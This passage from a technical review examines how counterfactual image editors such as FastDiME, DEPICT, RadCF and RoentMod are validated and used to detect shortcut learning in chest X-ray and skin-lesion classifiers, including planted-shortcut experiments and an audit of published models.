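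The classifier-based fine-tuning is harder to fix. Xia and colleagues compared an HVAE fine-tuned with the original method to one fine-tuned with the softer method proposed in 2024. The softer method reduced the unwanted rise in AUROC from 0.090 to 0.057 when they changed sex, but barely reduced it when they changed fluid (from 0.051 to 0.050). The team describes these values as averages over the unedited attributes, but the values for the diffusion models in the same comparison match those for a single attribute. The figures for the two kinds of model may therefore not be comparable.

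### What masks can protect

If the opacity lies entirely within RadEdit's keep mask, removing the drain can't erase it.

A mask that protects the rest of the image can also prevent the editor from completing the intended change. In Xing and colleagues' comparison of fluid edits, RadEdit with a mask preserved the apparent view in 99.5% of the images and the apparent sex in 97.2%, compared with 74.8% and 68.0% for SDXL without a mask. But RadEdit produced the requested fluid status in only 57% of the images, while SDXL did so in 78%.

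The mask may not explain all of the improvement, because RadEdit and SDXL are different models. The version of RadEdit that takes recorded attributes instead of text had no mask and still preserved view in 100% of the images and sex in 97.6%. The masked version's clearest advantage over it was in reversibility, with a distance of 0.107 compared with 0.174. Supplying recorded attributes may be enough to preserve those attributes, while a mask also protects features that nobody recorded.

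Masks don't help when the edited feature is view, age or sex, because the edit mask has to cover nearly the whole image and leaves little for the keep mask to protect. An auditor changing the view also can't solve this by putting a keep mask over the diseased area, because the opacity would keep its old shape and position while the ribs and heart around it moved, and the target classifier might respond to the mismatch.

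For these attributes, RadCF depends on *u*, the part of the image that the recorded attributes don't explain. In theory, *u* contains no information about those attributes, but in a version of the model with an unadapted encoder and decoder, Xing and colleagues could predict the view from *u* with a linear probe (AUROC 0.967) and, less accurately, the sex (0.761). Traces of the original view could therefore remain in an edited image even when a concept classifier recognises the new one.

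### When the check has the same bias as the editor

Concept classifiers are the main defence against unintended changes, but they often learn from the same correlated data as the editor. Melistas and colleagues, for example, train theirs on the observed data. A concept classifier trained this way may rely on the same shortcut that the auditor is investigating.

Suppose drains and opacities almost always appear together in the training data. The concept classifier for drains has learned to detect opacities, and the one for opacities has learned to detect drains. An auditor uses the editor to remove a drain, but the edit erases the opacity and leaves the drain. The drain classifier's output then indicates that the drain is gone, because the opacity is gone. The opacity classifier's output indicates that the opacity is intact, because the drain is still there. The edit passes both checks even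 though it removed the wrong feature.

This is an extreme case, but the choice of concept classifier also matters in practice. Xing and colleagues had six publicly available classifiers judge the fluid edits again, each with a threshold chosen on NIH-CXR14:

| Method | Share with the requested fluid status, team's concept classifiers | Same, six outside classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| RadCF | 0.659 | 0.320 to 0.472 |
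| HVAE, fine-tuned with classifiers | 0.991 | 0.627 to 0.766 |

The edits scored far lower with every outside classifier. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, which supports using such figures to compare editors. According to the text, RadCF stayed at the top, but in the paper's table the fine-tuned HVAE ranks above it for all six classifiers. Without fine-tuning, the HVAE's share was between 0.261 and 0.438. Fine-tuning clearly made the fluid easier for classifiers to recognise, but these figures can't show whether a radiologist would agree.

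Using six classifiers also doesn't make the check independent, because they can all make the same mistake if drains and fluid appear together in all the public collections they learned from.

The same circularity can affect attempts to repair a classifier. Xing and colleagues retrained and then tested classifiers on edited images. They edited the test images with a different version of the generator, because a classifier could otherwise pass just by learning the artifacts of the generator used for its training images. Both versions used the same pretrained model, though, so they may share some artifacts.

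### Independent checks

An auditor can make a concept classifier more trustworthy by training it on balanced data, in which the opacity is equally common with and without a drain. In the earlier table of 1,000 X-rays, only 50 showed the opacity without a drain and only 50 showed a drain without the opacity, so a fully balanced set would contain 50 X-rays of each of the four combinations, 200 in total. Reserving some X-rays with the rare combinations for testing makes sense, because a biased concept classifier fails on those images.

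Training separate concept classifiers for each group is another way to remove a correlation. Xing and colleagues trained a separate fluid classifier for each view, so that neither could use the view as a clue. But splitting the data leaves fewer training examples for each classifier. In the Brazilian dataset, 5% of the images showed fluid and 30% were front-to-back, and the fluid classifier for front-to-back images had an AUROC of only 0.66. Separating the views also doesn't prevent the classifiers from using drains, which may be a clue to fluid in both views.

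Human readers are probably the best check for visible features such as drains and opacities, and their judgments don't depend on the editor's training data. A radiologist should see edited and unedited images in random order, without knowing which are which, and record every feature of interest in each. Comparing the records for the two versions of an image shows what the edit changed. If the radiologist checks 100 randomly chosen edits and finds no erased opacity, the true share is probably below 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With an effect of 0.6 per erased opacity, the false drain effect would be at most about 0.018. If the radiologist checked only 30 edits and found no erased opacity, the false effect could be as large as about 0.06. Readers are less useful for sex or race, where a network may respond to differences that people can't see.

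Null edits show how much the editing process itself affects the target classifier, and they take almost no extra work. The auditor runs every image through the editor without changing any attribute, then compares the classifier's scores for the output and the original. In Xing and colleagues' study, an editor trained on CheXpert distorted NIH-CXR14 images around the lungs even when no attribute changed. Without null edits, an auditor might have attributed this distortion to the feature being edited. Adapting the editor's encoder and decoder to the new hospital's images reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.092 to 0.015.

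As a control in their own audit, the team flipped images, shifted them slightly and varied their brightness and colour. This shows whether the target classifier is sensitive to small disturbances in general. But these images never pass through the generator, so the control can't reveal distortions that the generator introduces, whereas a null edit can.

The remaining check is to run the same edited images through a reference classifier that does the same task but doesn't use the suspected feature. Any change in its score must come from unintended changes. In the example with the erased opacities, the score of a reference classifier that ignores drains would also fall by 0.18, and the auditor would see that removing the drain didn't cause the drop. If the target classifier's score fell by 0.30 and the reference classifier's by 0.18, the difference of 0.12 would better estimate reliance on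 the drain. Weng and colleagues' comparison of classifiers trained on skewed and balanced data works this way. This check needs no concept classifier, and it covers unintended changes that nobody thought to list.

Subtracting the reference classifier's response assumes that the two classifiers respond equally strongly to everything except the drain. If losing an opacity lowers the audited classifier's score by 0.6 but the reference classifier's by only 0.3, the subtraction removes only half of the false effect. The auditor also needs good reason to believe that the reference classifier ignores the feature, and a training set described as unbiased may not provide one. In the least biased set that Xing and colleagues built to study reliance on the view, 9.9% of the front-to-back images showed fluid, compared with 17.9% of the back-to-front ones, so a classifier trained on that set could still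 benefit from using the view.

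## Validation on medical images with planted shortcuts

Checking the edited images shows whether they are sound, but not whether the test correctly identifies a classifier's shortcuts. To check that, researchers need classifiers whose shortcuts they already know, but nobody knows exactly what a classifier trained on ordinary hospital data relies on. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut by selecting training images in which a feature such as a pacemaker accompanies the disease more often than usual. They then train a classifier on these images and see whether the test detects its reliance on the feature.

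Planting the same shortcut at several strengths helps expose a test that flags every classifier. Such a test would correctly flag a classifier trained on images where pacemakers and disease are strongly correlated, but it would also flag one trained on images where they are unrelated. The measured response should grow with the correlation and disappear when there is none.

Planting a shortcut sets how strongly a feature correlates with the disease in the training data, but the classifier may still learn little from that feature if the disease itself is easy to see. Researchers therefore compare the classifier's performance on a matched test set, which has the same correlation as the training data, and a balanced one, in which the feature and the disease are uncorrelated. If the shortcut is a pacemaker, for example, a classifier that detected only pacemakers would fall to an AUROC of 0.50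 on the balanced set. A large drop between the two sets therefore suggests that the classifier learned the shortcut.

Selecting real images also plants unintended features. Patients with pacemakers tend to be older, so if pacemakers predict the disease in a training set, signs of age probably do too. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this by digitally adding a hospital tag to X-rays, but a drain or a patient's age is much harder to add that way.

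### FastDiME at three levels of correlation

Weng and colleagues tested FastDiME on pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts, drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and ruler markings in photographs of malignant skin lesions. For each feature, they built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images had the feature, and trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on each set. At 50%, the feature carried no information about the label.

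The training sets were small, with 1,395 images for pacemakers, 2,771 for drains and 814 for rulers. The matched test sets had 349, 693 and 204 images, and the balanced ones had 388, 1,728 and 508. In the balanced test sets, FastDiME then removed the feature from every image that had it and added it to every image that didn't.

| Feature | Positives with the feature in training | AUROC, matched | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, balanced after editing | Average absolute change in score | Average change after removal | Average change after addition |
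|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
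| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

The classifiers clearly learned the shortcut when it was planted at 100%. Their AUROC fell by 0.28 to 0.40 from the matched test to the balanced test, compared with at most 0.02 for the classifiers trained on balanced data. The absolute change in score ranked the classifiers correctly for all three features, which is good evidence that FastDiME responds to the planted shortcut.

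Flipping the feature in a balanced set should leave the AUROC about the same, but the most biased classifiers' AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63 for pacemakers and from 0.70 to 0.79 for rulers. A likely reason is that the edits added only a faint version of the feature or left a faint remnant of it, which misled the classifiers less than the real feature did. If so, the score changes understate how much the classifiers rely on the feature.

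### Why a score change needs a reference model

An auditor normally has only one classifier and one average absolute change to interpret. A value of 0.12 would be almost as large as that of the most biased classifier for drains, but it is exactly the value for the pacemaker classifier trained on balanced data. No single cut-off works for all three features, because the balanced pacemaker classifier had a larger average change than the 75% classifiers for drains and rulers.

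Interpreting the number requires comparing it with the response of a reference model, here the classifier trained on balanced data. The 100% classifiers exceeded their references by 0.24 for pacemakers, 0.10 for drains and 0.10 for rulers. For the 75% classifiers, the differences were only 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01. Weng and colleagues give one value for each training set without an error range, so differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

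This is a serious weakness because 75% is a realistic level. It matches the share of collapsed-lung cases with drains in the Munich cohort, and it was enough to badly mislead Kina and Petersen's classifier.

The signed changes separate the classifiers much better. If a classifier has learned the planted shortcut, its score should fall when the feature disappears and rise when it appears. The larger of these two expected changes is 0.20 to 0.40 for the three classifiers at 100%, 0.09 to 0.14 at 75%, and 0.02 to 0.03 at 50%, so the levels no longer overlap. This is probably because random disturbances from editing largely cancel in a signed average.

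The same pattern appears in the supplement, where Weng and colleagues repeated the pacemaker test with two more powerful networks:

| Network | Positives with a pacemaker in training | AUROC, balanced | Average absolute change | Average change after removal | Average change after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 100% | 0.58 | 0.40 | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| | 75% | 0.76 | 0.11 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
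| | 50% | 0.78 | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| ViT | 100% | 0.57 | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| | 75% | 0.63 | 0.21 | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| | 50% | 0.66 | 0.13 | +0.04 | +0.02 |

For ConvNeXt, the absolute change at 75% was only 0.01 above the reference, but removing the pacemaker lowered the score by 0.11 at 75% and raised it slightly at 50%. The table also shows why an auditor should test both adding and removing a feature. Adding pacemakers did not change the most biased ViT's average score, but removing them lowered it by 0.39.

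The reference model is still needed with signed changes, because an unintended change that always pushes the score in the same direction will not cancel out. The team also planted smiles as a shortcut for predicting age in face photographs, and removing a smile lowered the balanced classifier's score by 0.09, which is as large as the expected change for the 75% ruler classifier. The comparison of the larger signed changes comes from inspecting results already in the table, so it needs a trial on new data.

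Ideally, an auditor would train several reference models with different random starting points, to see how much the number varies when there is no shortcut. The models can all use the same edited images, which take the most time to produce. FastDiME needed about 13.5 seconds per medical image on a data-centre graphics card, or roughly six and a half hours for the balanced drain set. Getting suitable training data is harder. A hospital that has bought a classifier may not know its architecture or have its training images, and to train a comparable reference model it would need enough patients with the disease but without the device, and vice versa.

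### Weak edits and estimated labels for drains

In the most biased classifier, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A plausible cause is that the edits did not fully remove the drains, as the weak edits in the separate test of image quality (on 164 X-rays with drains) already suggested. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that a counterfactual image should ideally change a single concept, but that the change must not be too subtle.

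The classifier may instead have relied on the tubes and wires that often accompany a drain, which would stay in the image after the edit and keep the score high. The first explanation would require a better editor, while the second would require testing more features. A radiologist could help tell them apart by counting how many of the edited images still show a drain.

The labels add further uncertainty. Weng and colleagues had no drain annotations for patients without a pneumothorax, so they trained a network on 3,543 annotated images and used its predictions for the rest. They kept the annotated images and those that the network scored above 0.8 or below 0.01. If the network misclassified other tubes as drains in patients without a pneumothorax, the planted shortcut was partly about tubes in general.

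Choosing confident predictions also favours conspicuous drains, which are probably easier for a classifier to learn and for FastDiME to edit than drains that are faint or half hidden behind the ribs.

### Shuffling age, sex and body mass index

Jabbour and colleagues planted features that a box drawn on the image cannot cover. Using MIMIC-CXR, which has 242,479 frontal X-rays with written reports, they trained three classifiers to detect pneumonia. In the data for each classifier, pneumonia coincided perfectly with one attribute: a body mass index above 30, an age above 60, or female sex. DEPICT then shuffled that attribute across the captions 25 times and generated new X-rays.

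| Planted feature | AUROC, real images | AUROC, regenerated images | AUROC after shuffling | Fall caused by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index above 30 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Age above 60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Female sex | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The falls are large, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after shuffling are far apart. A table in the supplement swaps the unshuffled values for age and body mass index. The values above match the main text, although the team's concept classifier recognised age better than body mass index, which would fit the supplement. DEPICT detected all three planted shortcuts whichever version is right.

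It did so under very favourable conditions. The classifiers were concept bottleneck models whose concepts included age, sex, body mass index and 13 findings such as fractures and fluid around the lung. Each classifier therefore received the planted feature directly as an input, and because that feature matched the label perfectly, using other features could do little to improve its predictions.

This also made the generator look better than it was. The target classifiers' AUROC fell by at most 0.04 on regenerated images, which counts as passing the test of generation. But the concept classifier was much worse at detecting several diseases in the same images. Depending on the test set, its AUROC fell by 0.14 to 0.31 for lung lesions, 0.13 to 0.24 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and 0.15 to 0.20 for fractures. For pneumothorax, the supplement's table shows falls of 0.08 to 0.17,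 but its text gives 0.23.

For these three classifiers, Jabbour and colleagues can reasonably argue that good performance on the generated images rules out reliance on the badly drawn findings. But a useful pneumonia classifier has to use the lungs, and if the generator draws them badly, it could well perform poorly on the generated images and fail this test. The experiment with planted shortcuts therefore gives little evidence about whether DEPICT would work on the classifiers that hospitals want to audit.

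Shuffling the attributes also changed what the concept classifier detected in the lungs, particularly opacities and lesions. Jabbour and colleagues therefore conclude only that each classifier relies on the planted feature "in some way", either directly or through findings that changed with it. The lung changes probably contributed little here, because the classifiers hardly needed the lungs. In an ordinary classifier that depends mostly on opacities and slightly on age, the same changes could account for most of the fall.

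The published results pair each classifier only with its own planted feature and include no pneumonia classifier without a planted shortcut. Shuffling sex for the classifier that relied on age would have been a simple check for false alarms.

### A planted link between view and fluid

Xing and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut in the finest steps. They drew ten training sets from NIH-CXR14, each with about 5,000 to 6,000 X-rays, that differed in how strongly the view predicted fluid around the lung. In the most biased set, 0.6% of the front-to-back images and 81.0% of the back-to-front images showed fluid, compared with 9.9% and 17.9% in the least biased set. The team expects the reverse pattern in hospitals, where fluid makes a front-to-back X-ray more likely.

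They trained a DenseNet-121 on each set, five times with different patients held out, and used RadCF to switch the view of every test image. The share of predictions that changed rose with the level of bias, from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). The response to the control images, with small shifts and colour changes, stayed flat across the ten levels, so the biased classifiers were not simply more sensitive to any disturbance.

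The result is convincing partly because RadCF switches the view reliably. But even at the lowest level, the view still weakly predicts fluid. A program that recognised only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on images with that mix of views and fluid, so some of the 11% may be reliance on the view. Some may also come from signs of fluid that changed with the view.

Xing and colleagues say that their method detects a shortcut that ordinary accuracy measures don't reveal, since the AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers. This claim is only partly persuasive. On test images as skewed as the most biased training set, a program that recognised only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.96. A classifier that depends so heavily on the view should have done almost as well, so the real test images were presumably much less skewed. On such images, the AUROC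 did reflect the problem, falling by about 0.12 across the ten classifiers. But an auditor with a single classifier and an AUROC of 0.72 still couldn't tell that the view was to blame.

In a second experiment, the team tried to remove the shortcut by adding images to the training data. They compared three remedies, each of which doubled the training set. The levels 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 are the intended share of patients with fluid whose X-rays were back-to-front:

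| Training data | Predictions that changed, 0.50 | Predictions that changed, 0.75 | Predictions that changed, 0.95 | AUROC on real images, 0.95 | AUROC on edited images, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Copies of images with rare combinations | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Cropped, rotated, recoloured or partly erased images | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 |
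| Images with the view switched (counterfactual augmentation) | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The figures for the untreated classifiers differ from those in the first experiment, with 0.593 instead of 0.47 at the strongest bias. The 0.593 comes from five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.197, so the two figures are compatible. Because results vary this much between runs, a single trained classifier provides little information about a particular level of bias.

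The untreated classifiers changed 25% of their predictions at the intermediate level, compared with 7% at the lowest level. This gap is several times the variation between runs and much clearer than the gap FastDiME found between its 75% and balanced classifiers. Moderate reliance on a feature therefore seems detectable when an editor can change that feature reliably.

Counterfactual augmentation reduced the change rate at the strongest bias from 0.593 to 0.115, far more than any other remedy. But the AUROC on real images barely moved, from 0.703 to 0.712. If the classifier had stopped relying on the misleading view and learned to look for fluid, its AUROC on these less skewed images should have improved more. It may partly have learned to ignore the traces RadCF leaves in an image, since the team's two versions of the generator may leave similar traces. Copying the rare images gave the best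 AUROC on real images, 0.734, even though almost half the predictions still changed with the view.

The edited images also help check the edits themselves. For the untreated classifier at the lowest level of bias, switching the view reduced the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.748, even though hardly any shortcut had been planted. The edit must therefore have weakened or distorted some of the evidence of fluid, or made the images unfamiliar in other ways. The change rate of 7% barely reflects this drop because it counts only predictions that cross the threshold of 0.5, and most scores probably lie well below that in data where about one patient in eight has fluid.

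### False alarms and harder controls

A hospital needs to know how often a test wrongly flags a sound classifier. There is little evidence on this. FastDiME's medical experiments include only five classifiers trained on balanced data, counting the two additional networks. Even if a test with a fixed cut-off flagged none of the five, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Weng and colleagues set no cut-off, so this calculation is hypothetical.

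Balanced training data is also the easiest kind of control. A harder one would be a classifier that relies on a feature that usually appears with the suspected one. Weng and colleagues give the example of pacemakers, which often appear with text markers in X-rays. A gap in AUROC can't show which of the two the classifier uses, and they see the ability to separate them as an advantage of editing the pacemaker alone. The argument is sound if the edit leaves the text untouched, but their experiments include no such pair. One could train a classifier on images where only the text predicts the disease, then see whether the pacemaker test correctly shows no reliance on the pacemaker.

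The classifiers in these studies were also weak. On balanced data, the best AUROC of any FastDiME chest X-ray classifier was 0.78. A network trained on only a few thousand images learns to detect a conspicuous pacemaker far more easily than an enlarged heart. A commercial product trained on hundreds of thousands of images may use the same shortcut more subtly, for instance only when the signs of disease are ambiguous. The average change in its output over a test set would then be small.

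### Beyond chest X-rays

The ruler experiment is the only one of these medical tests that doesn't use chest X-rays, and it gave the smallest margin at the 75% level. It also had the fewest training images, and its "malignant" group included dermatofibromas and vascular lesions, which are usually harmless. The AUROC of the 75% classifier fell by only 0.04 between the matched and balanced tests, so the network may have made little use of the rulers, in which case a small score change is the correct result.

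A method that works on drains or X-ray views may not work on other kinds of scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites earlier research that found the manufacturer of an MRI scanner to be a shortcut. Like the view of an X-ray, the manufacturer may affect the whole image, so an auditor would need an editor that can change the apparent scanner without changing the patient's anatomy. Xia and colleagues tested how cleanly a generator can edit breast density and skin markers in mammograms. This is a step towards such an audit, but they didn't test shortcut detection.

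The teams that developed FastDiME, DEPICT and RadCF also ran the validations above, and they chose the features and settings themselves. Other researchers can repeat much of this work because Weng and colleagues have published their code and their pacemaker and ruler annotations, and Xing and colleagues have published the code for RadCF.

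## Auditing published chest X-ray models

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know what an audit should find, but hospitals need to audit models whose shortcuts nobody planted. Cooke and colleagues published such an audit in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2026. They used RoentMod, their text-guided editor, to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four published models on the edited images. Each model scores each disease separately, so if the score rises for a disease that RoentMod did not add, the model may be using other diseases as a shortcut.

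The team suspected this kind of shortcut because a network that learns to predict many diseases at once can do fairly well with features that predict several of them. For example, an X-ray taken with the patient lying down suggests that the patient is very ill.

### The reader study

The team first checked the edits. They took 100 X-rays with no recorded findings from MIMIC-CXR and edited each one with eight prompts, which produced 800 images. Two readers, at least one of them a board-certified radiologist, examined 400 images each without knowing the prompts. They marked which of the eight findings they saw and could add a note about anything odd.

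The team counted 745 of the 800 images (93%) as realistic. An image passed unless a reader had written in the notes that it looked artificial. Cooke and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 preprint that the readers had seen no real images for comparison. The journal version adds a second study that mixed 504 edited images with as many real ones, and 97% of the edited images passed. The main text does not give the percentage of real images that passed.

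A radiologist's judgment is fairly weak evidence that a synthetic X-ray is realistic. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports that only 7 of 17 radiologists noticed that a set contained synthetic X-rays. Once they knew, they correctly judged 70% of the images in a set from RoentGen, the generator inside RoentMod. As Cooke and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier could respond to traces that people miss.

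The readers saw the prompted finding in 99% of the images for hernia and for lung mass, 97% for oedema, 93% for fluid around the lung, 92% for an enlarged heart and 89% for pneumonia. The rates were 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, and the two readers' results for these were inconsistent. The team dropped both findings from the audit.

The readers noted findings outside the list of eight in only 20 of the 800 images, which is 2.5%, although the article gives about 4%. Unrequested findings from the list were much more common. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images prompted for oedema and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. They also saw oedema in 46% of the images prompted for an enlarged heart.

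The readers did not record apparent age, sex or race. Min and colleagues show an example in which four earlier editing tools changed a patient's apparent age and race while adding oedema, so RoentMod's edits may need to be checked for similar changes. The team measured how far each edit moved the image from the original, but the result depended on the network used to measure the distance. With one network, the median distance was 185 for oedema edits, 144 for real follow-up X-rays of patients who had developed oedema, and 223 for edited X-rays of other patients. With another network, the edits were closer to the originals than the real follow-ups were.

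### How the scores changed

The audit covered six added findings and six scores, which makes 36 combinations for each model. In 30 of them, the score was for a disease the prompt did not mention.

The models' raw scores are not comparable, because a score of 0.3 may be high for one model and low for another. The team therefore converted each score to a percentile among the same model's scores for the whole collection. If a normal X-ray scores higher than 20% of the collection and its edited version scores higher than 70%, the shift is 50 percentile points. For each combination, the team reported the median shift across images.

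| Model | Training images | Shifts in the scores for other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision (All) | NIH-CXR14, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and PadChest | Strong for every score after adding a mass, fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart or oedema |
| TorchXRayVision (NIH) | NIH-CXR14 only | Weaker evidence of shortcuts |
| ElixrB | MIMIC-CXR and about 650,000 private X-rays from India and Illinois | Strong for every score, especially pneumonia and oedema (58 to 75 points) |
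| Ark+ | Six public collections, including MIMIC-CXR, NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert | Smallest overall, but an added mass raised every score by 20 to 58 points |

ElixrB and Ark+ are foundation models, trained on large collections for use in many tasks. Both tended to give higher oedema scores whatever RoentMod had added. The team found similar results when they started from normal X-rays in NIH-CXR14.

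A large shift in percentile can be a small change in the diagnosis. Only 0.3% of the team's NIH-CXR14 images show a hernia, so an X-ray at the 95th percentile for hernia should still count as negative. Normal X-rays can also rise many percentiles, because only 21% of the MIMIC-CXR images have no recorded finding and most of the others should score higher for something. The shifts are good evidence that the scores respond to the edits, but they don't show how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

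To check what had caused the changes, the team compared heatmaps from before and after each edit for the image pairs with the largest and smallest changes in score. For TorchXRayVision (NIH), the highlighted area moved to the added disease instead of the place where the scored disease would normally appear. A shortcut would be expected to produce this shift, but a new mass could also be highlighted because it is conspicuous. In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the classifier has learned to rely on them.

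### Diseases that the editor added unasked

Before the audit, the team discarded images that readers had judged unrealistic or that contained an unrequested finding outside the list of eight. They kept images with an unrequested finding from the list, including all those with enlarged hearts.

A higher score for an enlarged heart after an oedema edit is not evidence of a shortcut, because the heart was enlarged in 92% of those images and a good model should score them higher.

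The other edits are less clear, but using medians helps. Suppose RoentMod enlarges the heart in 40 of 100 images when it adds a mass, and a model responds only to the heart. Its score for an enlarged heart will rise in 40 images and stay the same in 60, so the median shift will be zero. A large median shift must have another cause. This reasoning fails as the share of images with enlarged hearts approaches half. It also assumes that the hearts in the other 60 images didn't grow at all, but a heart could grow enough to change a percentile without looking enlarged to a reader.

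This objection applies least to the rises in hernia scores. Cooke and colleagues report no tendency for RoentMod to add hernias unasked, yet the hernia score rose in all four models when RoentMod added other diseases, so something other than a hernia must have raised it. It is harder to establish which disease did so. After an oedema edit, the enlarged heart could be responsible. That is less likely after a mass edit, because the heart was enlarged in at most half of the images. Ark+'s higher scores for hernia and for fluid around the lung after a mass edit are therefore among the more convincing results.

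Comparing models also helps, because they all scored the same kind of edited images. On real MIMIC-CXR images, Ark+ had a higher AUROC than ElixrB for all six findings, so Ark+ should be at least as good at detecting diseases that RoentMod added by accident. Where ElixrB's scores rose much further than Ark+'s, correct detection of such diseases probably doesn't explain the larger rise, though ElixrB could still be more sensitive to traces of the editing.

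Such traces could plausibly explain the oedema scores of both foundation models. If a model's score rises regardless of the prompt, the model may be responding to something all the edits share, such as a slight haze. The audit compared real originals with edited images and reported no null edits. The team could have made null edits by running the normal X-rays through RoentMod with the prompt "no acute cardiopulmonary process", which they already used to generate normal images for training. If the oedema score rose after that edit too, the added diseases would not be the cause.

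The most direct way to test the remaining shifts is to keep only the images in which readers saw the prompted finding and nothing else. The readers' labels are public, so other researchers could do this without a new reader study. For fluid, pneumonia, hernia and mass, removing the images with enlarged hearts would leave at most 50 to 65 of the 100 images per finding. For an enlarged heart, removing the images with oedema would leave at most 54. For oedema, at most 8 images would qualify, so an auditor who wanted 50 would need readers to label more than 600 edited images. Only one reader saw each of the 800 images, and agreement on oedema was poor in the second study, so a second reader should confirm the selection.

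### When one disease is evidence for another

Even if the added disease raised the other scores, this may not be a fault, because doctors also use one disease as evidence for another. A patient with oedema is more likely to have an enlarged heart, and a model that estimates probabilities should take this into account when the outline of the heart is hard to see.

Some researchers deliberately build links between diseases into their models. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (*C²A*, 2026) start from a graph of how often diseases occur together in the training labels and let the model share evidence between related findings. They report the largest gains for diseases that often accompany others and are hard to locate, including a 1.5-point gain over a comparison method for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue).

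Dependence on co-occurring diseases can be useful for detecting one disease and misleading for another. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022) compares chest CT classifiers trained on one disease with classifiers trained on several. The multi-disease classifier identified atelectasis better when there was also fluid around the lung, which makes medical sense. But the single-disease classifier achieved the higher AUROC for lung nodules, apparently by detecting larger, easier-to-detect diseases that often accompany them, so it would be a poor tool for finding a nodule in an otherwise healthy lung.

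The objection is weaker in this audit because the original X-rays were normal. If the heart is plainly visible and of normal size, oedema elsewhere in the image shouldn't make the model report an enlarged heart. There is also no obvious medical reason for a lung mass to raise every other score, including the one for hernia. A link between a mass and pneumonia is easier to defend, since pneumonia is common in patients with lung cancer.

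An auditor could compare the size of each shift with the difference in disease rates among real patients. Suppose 10% of patients without oedema and 30% of patients with it have pneumonia. If adding oedema raises a model's estimated probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.70, the model relies on oedema far too much, even though some increase is reasonable. This comparison needs calibrated probabilities, because percentile shifts don't give the model's estimated probability of disease.

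### Retraining with edited images

The team then tried to remove the shortcuts by training a new DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real X-rays from NIH-CXR14 and 136,000 synthetic ones. RoentGen generated normal X-rays, and RoentMod added one disease to each of the copies of them. For diseases that the prompt didn't mention, the training label was the share of images in which the readers had seen them. For example, an oedema image had a label of 0.92 for an enlarged heart.

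The table lists the AUROC of TorchXRayVision (NIH), then that of the new model. Both have the same architecture, but TorchXRayVision (NIH) was trained only on real images. NIH-CXR14 is the internal test set, and the other two datasets are external.

| Finding | NIH-CXR14 | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907, 0.950 | 0.734, 0.798 | 0.890, 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766, 0.901 | 0.702, 0.762 | 0.762, 0.796 |
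| Fluid around the lung | 0.862, 0.909 | 0.822, 0.851 | 0.832, 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678, 0.746 | 0.525, 0.549 | 0.664, 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820, 0.922 | Not recorded | 0.784, 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810, 0.854 | 0.565, 0.578 | 0.841, 0.833 |

The internal gains range from 0.04 to 0.14. The abstract still gives 3% to 19%, which matches the table in the preprint but not the published one. On PadChest, five of the six findings improved by 0.01 to 0.11, and the sixth, lung mass, got slightly worse.

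The new model outperformed TorchXRayVision (NIH) on most tests, but the comparison can't show that removing shortcuts was the reason. The two models came from different training runs with different splits of the real data, and the new one had 136,000 extra images. A fair control would use the same training procedure and the same real images without the synthetic ones. It is also unclear how the real data was split. The 65,315 real training images outnumber the 64,628 in the whole NIH-CXR14 cohort as the article defines it, so some must come from outside that cohort. TorchXRayVision (NIH) may have trained on some of the test images, in which case the true gain would be larger than the measured one.

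There are also ways to improve a model other than removing a shortcut. Ark+ had the smallest shifts overall, though adding a mass still changed all of its scores. It reached 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.675 for the new model.

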